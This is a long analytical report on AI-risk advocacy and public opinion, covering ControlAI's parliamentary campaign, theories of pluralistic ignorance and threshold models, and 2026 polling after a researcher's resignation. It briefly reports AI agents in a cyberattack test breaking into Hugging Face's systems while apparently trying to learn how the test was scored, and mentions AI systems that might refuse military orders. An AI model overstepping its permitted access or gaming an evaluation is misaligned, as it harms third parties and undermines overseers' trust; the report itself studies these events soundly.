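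The article compares the campaign with eight others and ranks it at or near the top for speed, although only about three of ControlAI's staff worked on the British Parliament. The comparison is less favorable if only Westminster is counted, where ControlAI gained about six supporters a month. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, gained about seven MPs a month in 2011, and Zero Hour, a climate campaign, has gained just under four parliamentarians a month since 2020. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law gained about ten MPs a month from 2005 and got its law, though it had far more staff and asked for less commitment. But these other campaigns all worked on subjects that politicians already knew, unlike ControlAI.

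The people who reported these figures have an interest in the result. They belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, which they disclose, and they want donors to give ControlAI more money. Politicians who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI are probably more open to the message than those who don't. García Martínez herself thinks that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI helped. The request was also fairly mild, since the government had already promised regulation, so a politician who signed wouldn't necessarily vote for a ban.

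ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, who have little power over policy, while the AI industry and its allies concentrate on ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 recorded ministerial meetings for the industry and its allies, and about one for ControlAI.

By September 2026 ControlAI had drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced it. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government said it was the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The tactic fits Kingdon's account, because the campaign had a policy ready in the month that public alarm broke out and lacked only the government's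 support.

ControlAI is now using the same method elsewhere. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and staff from more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026).

### What is known about lawmakers' views

Few researchers have asked lawmakers about AI, and the studies published in 2025 and 2026 mostly rely on older data. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and about 500 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share of officials who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Across both surveys, 52% felt too poorly informed to make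 decisions about AI.

Hatz and colleagues can't be sure that ChatGPT caused the change. But few of these officials can have had a private briefing on AI risk, so many presumably changed their minds for the same reasons as their constituents. The survey also asked mainly about issues such as surveillance, jobs and misinformation, so it is a poor guide to how officials see the risk of extinction.

State legislators are even harder to study. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and 129 offices replied, or about 2%. Those who answer a survey about AI are likely to be unusually interested in it.

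*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the one good experiment on what gets legislators' attention. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received expert information, some a story, and some only background on the think tank. Compared with background alone, expert information raised engagement by 28% and a story raised it by 34%, so the two worked about equally well. Emails about ethics also worked as well as emails about economic and technological competition. Engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for or attending a webinar, which takes much less commitment than sponsoring a bill. Still, the results suggest that specialists can include stories in a briefing and be taken seriously.

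The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a congressional roundtable in April at which each member raised worries. One was concerned about civil servants typing sensitive data into chatbots, another about fake pornography, and a third about AI systems that might refuse on moral grounds to let the armed forces kill. They agreed that AI was worrying but seemed to worry about different things, which makes it difficult to agree on a law.

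### Quiet persuasion or a public campaign?

People who worry about AI have long disagreed about whether to campaign publicly. Those who prefer quiet persuasion argue that a few hundred researchers, executives and officials make most of the decisions that matter, and that advocates can explain a complicated risk to them accurately. Asilomar is their best precedent. A public campaign has to simplify the risk, and it may make enemies of people who would otherwise have ignored the subject.

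Supporters of public campaigning reply that private persuasion wears off. In 2023 the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI, and when ControlAI began its work he was apparently the only serving legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk. A year later he co-chaired the House task force on AI and doubted that Congress needed to crack down. He wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent, according to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. His Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, and said that more lawmakers now openly questioned the danger. A legislator without worried voters behind him can change his mind again after the next meeting, and the companies can afford more meetings than campaigners can. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal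 lobbyists employed by Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI in 2024.

She also thinks advocacy urgently needs more resources, because overworked politicians have little time to find and decipher technical papers. But she accepts that advocates still need research to answer someone like Lieu, because they can only say exactly what harm a law would prevent if somebody has worked it out.

The two approaches conflict less in practice than the arguments for them suggest. García Martínez uses polls and newspaper articles, both products of public attention, to persuade politicians in private. Cambridge's citizens had something specific to examine because scientists had already held their own meeting.

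### Warnings that attract developers

People who hear a warning about a dangerous technology can also conclude that it is worth having. In a 2011 paper the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. One type is the attention hazard, in which a speaker shows ill-intentioned people where to look by stressing facts that may already be public. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, a leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make.

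Something similar happened with AI, although the people involved had good intentions. Elon Musk read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In early 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he emailed Musk that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. They and others founded OpenAI in December. Six years later, some of its staff left and founded Anthropic, largely because they worried about safety. Two of the companies now racing to build the most powerful AI therefore exist partly because their founders took the warnings seriously.

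This history, which critics of publicity often cite, is at least as much evidence against quiet persuasion. Musk and Altman were the kind of well-connected people that a discreet campaign tries to reach, and unlike most of the public, they had the money and contacts to start a laboratory. Szilard's private letter likewise helped to start the project that built the first atomic bombs. Silence might not have kept AI safe anyway, since Google bought DeepMind before OpenAI existed. Every government and large investor has now heard of AI, so an attention hazard is a weak reason for silence about AI in general, though it remains a strong reason for silence about dangerous details, such as how to use AI to make a virus.

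### Does publicity turn the risk into a party issue?

Some advocates fear that AI will divide Americans by party, as climate change has. If people follow elite cues and the two parties' leaders send opposite ones, more publicity could raise concern in one party and lower it in the other. Brulle and Jenkins acknowledge deep partisan divisions over the environment but still advise campaigners to tie their message to a political strategy, because they think education alone is unlikely to produce lasting support.

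Jacobson and colleagues studied how, between 2019 and 2022, American states passed early AI laws without much partisan conflict. Neither party was yet identified with AI. Legislators could present the same bill as a matter of insurance or civil rights, for example, and advocates chose whichever policy area was least divisive. Four things can make AI bills partisan: rival definitions of the problem, policy tools that one party dislikes, spokespeople whom one party distrusts, and a link to a subject the parties already fight over. The researchers think the opportunity for cooperation has since narrowed, as lobbying has become better organised and legislators have moved from studying AI to restricting it.

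More encouragingly, support for regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republican local officials and from 75% to 84% among Democratic ones in a year when publicity about AI grew rapidly. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. Officials from both parties had similar expectations of what AI would do and disagreed more about policy. This suggests that attention to a danger need not divide people by party, and that division is more likely when campaigners propose a remedy. Campaigners can reduce this risk by recruiting visible supporters from both sides early, as the 2025 statement did with Bannon and Rice. This approach fits the results of Kahan's study with fictional experts.

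### Do radicals help moderates?

A campaign that goes public can't choose everyone who joins it. Some people who fear AI will block roads or damage property, and moderate campaigners worry that politicians will treat all campaigners as extremists. But a radical group could also make the moderates look reasonable. Sociologists call both possibilities radical flank effects.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, which in some versions was radical. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, people supported the moderate group more. Every version described the moderates in the same way, but they seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified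 with them more. Support for the moderates did not increase when the other group had radical aims but used ordinary tactics.

Some evidence of this comes from outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. This is a correlation, but it fits the experiments.

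The radicals themselves may lose support. In 2020 Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests, such as blocking traffic or vandalism, made people less supportive of the movement that carried them out. Participants in Simpson's experiments also read clear descriptions of two separate groups, whereas an opponent can try to blur the distinction between them. The studies measured public opinion, and a legislator who has been threatened, or has had to pass a blockade on the way to work, may react differently to a polite request for a meeting.

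Much of the radicalism over AI so far has been in the demands. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want a worldwide halt but pursue it through books and talks. Many campaigners hope that such demands make testing and audits look moderate, but in the 2022 experiments radical aims alone did not have this effect. García Martínez instead asked lawmakers to support regulation first, and argued for a ban once they knew her and the subject.

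## How scattered worry becomes shared concern

Campaigners can persuade many people one at a time without starting a public debate, because worried people often keep quiet. Whether they speak up depends partly on what they think others believe. Psychologists and sociologists have studied this silence for decades, mostly in settings unrelated to technology. In September 2026, alarm about AI spread across the United States within days, providing a real case for testing their theories.

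### A room filling with smoke

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students in New York to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, smoke began coming through a vent in the wall. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror to see whether anyone would leave to report it. They ended the experiment after six minutes, by which time the smoke made it hard to see.

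| Who was in the room | Result |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students reported the smoke (75%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students reported it (10%) |
| Three students, none of them actors | Somebody reported it in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

Most of the groups of three students stayed where they were and kept writing. If the students had behaved as they did alone, at least one person in a group would have reported the smoke about 98% of the time.

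The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people hold a view privately but each believes that few others do. Nobody wants to be seen panicking over nothing, so each student tries to look calm while he works out whether the smoke is dangerous. The other two seem calm to him because they are doing the same thing.

Students who hadn't reported the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. So other people's calm may change what a person believes as well as what they dare to do. With AI, some people may hide their worry out of embarrassment, while others may not be worried because nobody around them seems to be.

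The experiment was small, but later work broadly supports it. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined studies of more than 7,700 people and found that people were less likely to help when bystanders were present, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. A 2019 study, which Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* describes as the first large real-life test, examined security-camera footage of 219 public disputes in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in in about 91% of the disputes, and help was more likely when more people were present.

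This is compatible with the smoke experiment, because a street fight is easy to recognize. People seem to take their cue from others mainly when they can't tell whether there is an emergency, and most people can't tell with AI.

### Why worried people stay silent

Researchers have found pluralistic ignorance in many settings. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a paper on whether groups of AI agents show it too, reviews the studies of humans. In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that American college students thought other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking than they were themselves. In a 2022 study by Gregg Sparkman and colleagues, between 66% and 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but on average people guessed that only 37% to 43% did.

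Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can change their behaviour quickly. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied young married men in Saudi Arabia, most of whom privately thought women should be allowed to work outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told some of the men the true figure, without giving them any argument for women's employment. Of these men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest.

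Something similar may have happened in the British Parliament, where insiders had wrongly told ControlAI that no politician would sign a statement mentioning extinction. To find out whether the public makes the same mistake, a pollster would have to ask people both how worried they are about AI and how worried they think others are.

In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described what she called the spiral of silence. She argued that people fear isolation, because a group can punish members who don't conform, so they keep track of which opinions are gaining support. Those who think their opinion is losing support say less about it. The opinion then seems rarer than it is, and more of the people who hold it fall silent.

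AURA Lab's *Spiral of silence* traces the theory to a puzzle in the 1965 West German election. The two main parties were level in voting intentions, but expectations about who would win swung sharply. Noelle-Neumann, who proposed the theory, later tested it by asking people whether they would discuss a controversial subject with a stranger on a long train journey. Those who thought most people agreed with them were more willing to talk.

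People tend to be slightly more willing to speak up when they believe others agree with them. Jörg Matthes and colleagues (2018) combined 66 studies with over 27,000 participants and found a correlation of only 0.10 between the two. The correlation was much higher, at 0.34, when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about an issue that affected them directly. This may be because people care more about the opinions of those they will see again than about the disapproval of strangers. Campaigners who want worried people to speak up may therefore do better to start with families and workplaces than with national polls.

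### Why AI may have no fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Some people argued that it was too early to work on its dangers and that everyone would start once AGI was clearly near. Yudkowsky replied that no event would make it clear to everyone that AGI was near.

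He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. People still leave the building when it rings because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too, which makes it socially safe to leave. Someone who reacts to smoke risks being the only one who does.

Yudkowsky argued that there would be many warning signs with AI, but that people would always be able to dispute them. Whenever a computer mastered something difficult, such as chess or Go, sceptics could say that the task was easier than people had thought. Leading experts would not settle the matter either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

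Yudkowsky suggests a way for people to find out why they are hesitating. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within a certain number of years, but feels too uncertain to act, can imagine that everybody else gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting now feels much easier, the probability wasn't what made her hesitate, because it hasn't changed.

This account of embarrassment is persuasive, but it leaves out the students who decided that the smoke was steam. Someone who is unsure about AI may be partly reasonable to hesitate, because seeing that most experts are calm gives her some reason to worry less, just as she would have reason to worry more if they were all frightened.

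Another objection, from a reader of the essay, was that people respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, so governments or companies could perhaps choose a warning sign in advance and rehearse their response to it. Yudkowsky had already said he doubted that any two people would choose the same sign.

### How one person can make a difference

If people wait for each other to act, a danger that worries nearly everyone may cause no public reaction, or a sudden one. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) showed how little may separate the two outcomes. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before she does, so someone with a threshold of zero will act alone.

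Let r be the share of people who have acted so far, and let F(r) be the share whose threshold is r or lower. Everyone in the second group now has enough company to act, so participation moves from r to F(r). The same step repeats with the new share and stops when r = F(r), because everyone still waiting needs more company than there is.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the next person, and eventually all 100 join in. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else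 would join because everyone else would need to see at least two rioters.

The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as peaceful citizens with one troublemaker among them. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does. By the same reasoning, people may be worried even when nobody takes up a warning, and they may be no more worried than before when a public uproar breaks out.

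He got a similar result from more realistic crowds, in which most people's thresholds cluster around an average of 25 out of 100. If thresholds vary only moderately, about six people end up rioting. When the standard deviation of the thresholds passes roughly 12.2, the number of rioters jumps to nearly 100 even though the average is the same, so a society could pass such a point without anyone noticing.

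Friends also influence whether people speak up. Suppose a woman will speak up once half of a crowd of 100 has done so, and 48 have. Twenty of the 100 are her friends, 15 of whom have spoken, and she counts each friend twice. That makes her count 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so she speaks up too. A worry may therefore spread faster in a company or profession whose members know each other than in the country as a whole.

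The model's main weakness is that nobody can see other people's thresholds. Researchers usually infer them from what people did, which lets the model explain any outcome after the event. The example of the single missing rioter can also mislead if taken too literally for a large country. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, found that results are less fragile if people sometimes act at random, because somebody will occasionally fill a gap in the thresholds. This mattered more in larger groups. In a country of over 300 million people, if one researcher doesn't resign, another may well do so a few months later.

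### Can a quarter of the people change everyone else?

Campaigners sometimes say that a cause wins once 25% of people support it. The figure comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which tested whether a committed minority can overturn an established convention.

In one experiment, 194 people played a naming game in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing, but every group soon settled on a single name.

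The researchers then added people instructed to use a different name and never give in. In five groups, these people made up less than 25% of the total, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five, they made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other participants switched in every group. In one comparison, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

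Centola and colleagues wrote that they did not expect 25% to be a universal figure. In their model, it depends on how many past encounters people remember, and a smaller minority is enough when they remember fewer. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, found that a very small minority can be enough in a model where people meet in groups and are slow to change their views.

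The figure also doesn't transfer to political concern about AI. Participants in the experiment had no reason to prefer one name to another and lost money whenever they disagreed with a partner, whereas a person who worries about AI doesn't need her neighbour to agree. No one in the experiment campaigned for the old name, but companies with a great deal of money at stake are trying to influence what people think about AI.

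The committed minority also repeated its choice in every round. Someone who tells a pollster that she worries about AI has made no such commitment, and may not mention the subject again for a year. If it were enough for 25% of poll respondents to express worry, AI would have become a leading political issue long ago. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023.

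### Focusing events and fading attention

A sudden event can draw many people's attention at once, so they don't have to wait for each other. The political scientist Thomas Birkland called this a focusing event. By his definition, it is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and the harm is concentrated in one place or group. Officials and the public also learn of it at about the same time, which gives government and industry little chance to prepare their version of the story.

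Birkland studied American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. But disasters didn't always have this effect. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers pressed for measures to reduce future damage. No comparable group did so after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. A disaster seems to help most when people already have a proposal, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

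Even when an event attracts attention to a problem, that attention may not last. In a 1972 article about environmental problems, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts and interest groups care about a problem. Then an event alarms the public, which is confident that society can solve the problem. People gradually realise what a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest falls as they become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about it, and another issue replaces it. The problem then receives only occasional attention, though laws and agencies created in the second stage often survive.

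Downs thought only some issues went through the cycle. An issue was likely to do so when most people weren't suffering from the problem, when a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and when the problem wasn't exciting enough to hold the public's interest. He expected concern about the environment to fade more slowly than concern about most other issues, partly because people could see pollution and could blame it on a few rich and powerful villains.

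Advanced AI clearly meets the second of these conditions. It also meets the first with respect to extinction, since nobody has suffered from that yet. Downs's theory therefore suggests that attention to AI will fade, though perhaps slowly, because AI is not dull and a few large companies are easy to blame.

### July to September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI called this a "warning shot". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part and that they seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the test was scored. The news disturbed people in Washington, but most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had never heard of it.

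On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI of racing to build AI that could improve itself. *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he also called for more coordination across the industry and argued that companies should not settle safety questions in private. The post had 104 million views by the next day and 142 million by Thursday morning. X can count the same person many times, so far fewer people may have read it.

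Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what its designers intend, soon replied that he agreed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of this happening in the next decade at over 10%. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, thought his reply mattered more than the resignation. Companies can usually dismiss a former employee as bitter or badly informed, but that is difficult when a current senior researcher agrees with him.

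VandeHei and Allen describe how members of Congress from both parties were responding by Wednesday afternoon. The Democratic senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Lieu, who had doubted in 2024 that Congress needed to crack down, renewed his call for an AI "kill switch". Bernie Sanders invited senators to a briefing on the dangers. Even Ted Cruz, a Republican who had loudly pressed for America to stay ahead of China in AI, wanted guardrails and called the risks "dangerous and frightening".

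The alarm soon reached people who don't follow technology news. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) describes worries intensifying in offices and at the dinner table. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder read the warnings on her phone after taking her children to school. She studies AI's effects on jobs, but said she reacted "as a mother".

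Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown came next, followed by the other executives' endorsements. President Trump dismissed the alarm.

### Why did this warning spread?

Others had already said nearly everything Coxon said. VandeHei and Allen write that Amodei and many others had given them similar warnings for years, while Coxon was a junior employee who had worked at Anthropic for only four months. Far more famous people signed the open letters of 2023. Those letters attracted attention, but they did not get the whole country talking about extinction. Concern about AI also grew that year, though the release of ChatGPT may explain much of the growth.

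The Hugging Face break-in is one likely reason for the difference. In 2023 anyone who warned that AI might escape human control was making a forecast, but by September 2026 they could point to an incident. Engagious's focus groups suggested that the break-in made catastrophe easier to believe in. The break-in fits only part of Birkland's definition, because it was sudden and suggested that greater harm was possible, but most of the public heard about it late or not at all. Coxon's resignation did reach the public but wasn't harmful in itself, so the two events together may have had an effect that neither could have had alone.

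People were also angrier at AI companies than they had been in 2023. According to VandeHei and Allen, the backlash had until then centred on jobs, fake images, electricity bills and data centres, and a congressional election was approaching. A politician whose voters were already complaining about data centres took less of a risk by talking about extinction. This doesn't mean voters had come to fear extinction.

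Pluralistic ignorance could explain the speed. Open Magazine's *AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some experts inside AI companies privately put the risk of extinction within a decade in double digits. Hubinger's reply made one such estimate public, which must have made it easier for others to give theirs. The huge number of views may have had a similar effect on ordinary readers by showing them that many others had seen the same warning.

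If silence had been hiding existing worry, people should have begun to talk more without changing their opinions much. Quinnipiac's polls found little change between March and September, but YouGov's found growing worry. Neither pollster asked people what they thought others believed, so these polls can't test the explanation directly.

The order in which politicians spoke also looks like Granovetter's model, in which people with low thresholds go first and make it easier for the rest to follow. But nobody had measured the politicians' thresholds. They could all have been reacting to the same news, and Cruz might have said the same thing if Murphy and Lieu had kept quiet.

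Luck may also have played a part. Granovetter calculated that if many crowds of 100 were drawn at random from a city where thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 99, about half would have at most one rioter, even though they came from the same population as the crowds that rioted. So some of the warnings that faded between 2023 and 2026 might have spread if a few more people had happened to respond. But luck alone seems a poor explanation, because there had been so many warnings and both AI and public opinion had changed so much. A reasonable guess is that the break-in and the existing anger made a wave of alarm likely in 2026, and that which warning started it was a matter of chance.

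### Did Yudkowsky's prediction fail?

Yudkowsky predicted in his essay that if a general panic ever came, its timing would be a coincidence and it would be "set off by a Hollywood movie, and focused on relatively trivial dangers". He was wrong about the trigger and the focus. A researcher's resignation set off the alarm of September 2026, which centred on extinction, the danger Yudkowsky himself fears most.

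He was also too pessimistic about the leaders of the field. He expected the heads of important AI research groups to keep writing articles that called such fears foolish almost until the end. Some still do, but the heads of several leading companies have endorsed a slowdown in principle.

His main claim has held up better. He predicted that no sign short of AGI itself would convince everyone that it was near. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes such a sign, a "fire alarm", from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. By that definition, the Hugging Face break-in was a warning shot. It also suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as a fire alarm if people had agreed beforehand on what it meant. AI reached that standard in 2025 without general alarm. In September 2026, people who heard the same warnings still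 disagreed about whether the warnings were sincere, exaggerated or wrong.

But people apparently don't need to be sure that a danger is real before they discuss it, provided that enough others are discussing it too. In September, senators from both parties talked about extinction without seeming to worry that they would look foolish, even though there was no general agreement that AGI was close. Yudkowsky thought people would feel safe acting only once everybody agreed on that, but it seems they can feel safe without such agreement.

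Whether that amounts to a fire alarm depends on what people do next. A fire alarm gets people out of a building because they all know where the exits are, but politicians who agreed in September that AI was frightening had very different ideas about what to do.

### Had attention faded by December?

Officials were still acting on AI at the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times reported that on 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters, the White House announced a deadline on 3 December for AI companies to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors.

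This is weak evidence that the public was still paying attention. A lawsuit can take months to prepare, and Downs expected institutions to keep working after most people had lost interest. Weekly counts of news stories and searches would be more informative, as would polls in which people name the country's main problems without choosing from a list. Asking people directly whether AI worries them could miss a decline in attention, because their answers measure concern rather than salience.

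Downs gave no lengths for his stages, so almost any level of interest in December, less than three months after Coxon's post, would fit one of them. His theory would be harder to defend if attention were still high after people had learned what they would have to give up to slow AI. Further incidents could also revive attention before then. Unlike an oil spill, which ends when the oil stops flowing, AI development continues, and each more capable system that companies release gives people a new reason to take notice.

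## Why widespread concern may not become a political priority

In a Quinnipiac University poll in late September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Yet few voters seem to have had AI in mind when they elected a new Congress less than six weeks later. How pollsters measure concern explains part of this gap. The rest exists because people can worry about one danger and still care more about something else.

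### Prompted and unprompted concern

Quinnipiac raised the idea that AI might threaten human survival and then asked people how concerned they were. Of the respondents, 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Someone could honestly answer "somewhat" even if they put the risk at 1% and had never thought about it before the interview.

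Open-ended questions test whether people think of a risk without being prompted. The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction, and counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk, but not someone who only writes "technology". The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the next survey.

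These surveys are small. The one that found 24% had 300 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five points. The observatory itself calls the method rough, because some participants don't take the questions seriously and others contradict themselves. It trusts the upward trend more than any single figure, which seems right.

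The open-ended question also misses people who fear AI but think that nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are each more likely to end humanity. They count as unaware, though such cases are probably rare, according to the write-up, because few people have three other extinction risks in mind. So most Americans will agree that extinction from AI is worrying if someone else raises it, but only a minority will think of AI themselves when asked about extinction. Presumably far fewer would mention it if asked about the country's problems in general.

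People who say they are concerned may also be thinking of different dangers. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

### Why different polls can't be joined into a trend

In a mid-September Politico poll, 63% of Americans said there was at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. According to The Express Tribune, 17% called this outcome almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Quinnipiac's figure of 73% came less than two weeks later, but the ten-point difference doesn't show that alarm rose, because the polls asked different questions. Politico asked how big the risk was, and Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about it. A person who thinks extinction is unlikely can still be very concerned about it.

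Answers to questions about slowing AI down vary just as much. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% thought slower development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. The Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC (AP-NORC, 2026) asked 2,140 adults about the current pace instead. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

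Support for stopping AI development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Politico found 48% in favour of a pause and 31% in favour of carrying on, but it apparently offered no middle option, so some people who would have preferred a slowdown probably chose the pause. Supporters and opponents of a pause can therefore each cite an accurate figure that suits their case.

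### What changed during 2026

Pollsters have to repeat a question in the same way to find out whether opinion has moved. Quinnipiac repeated its question about daily life, and the answers barely changed between March and September. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that events in September transformed opinion, although a question about daily life might not detect a new fear of catastrophe.

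Reuters/Ipsos has asked since March whether AI is having a positive or negative impact on society. The share who said "negative" rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. But the September poll had a margin of error of three points. If August's was similar, the margin on the difference is about four points, so the rise could be chance. Half of the participants in September chose neither answer.

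*Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) presents better evidence of change, from a much larger Pew Research Center survey in October. More people worried that AI was moving too fast. More also expected it to harm the environment and schools over the next 20 years, and young adults accounted for much of that rise. Neither subject has much to do with Coxon's warning, and an October survey can't show how much of the year's change happened before September.

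Chapman University asks Americans every year how afraid they are of each item on a long list. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that fears about AI reached the top ten for the first time in the spring 2026 survey. AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh.

| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked | Result | Reported change |
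|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman University | Spring 2026 | How afraid are you of each item on a list? | AI harming politics 3rd, AI hurting the economy 7th | First time in the top ten |
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate | None |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | Is AI's impact on society positive or negative? | 39% negative, 11% positive | 36% negative in August |
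| CBS News | Published 18 September | Do you worry that AI will act on its own to harm people? | Most do | None |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned | None |
| Quinnipiac | Same poll | Will AI do more harm or good in your daily life? | 53% harm, 34% good | Little change since March |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast | None |
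| Pew | 12–18 October, 5,273 adults | What effect will AI have on parts of American life over 20 years? | More negative on several subjects | Sharp rise for the environment and schools |

*American polls on AI in 2026. Questions are paraphrased. "None" means that the pollster's report compares the answer with no earlier one.*

Answers to the repeated questions suggest that attitudes soured gradually over the year. The main change in September was that people talked more openly about catastrophe, as one would expect if many had already been worried but quiet.

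### Opinion in other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally concerned and excited. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned, but only 16% of South Koreans were.

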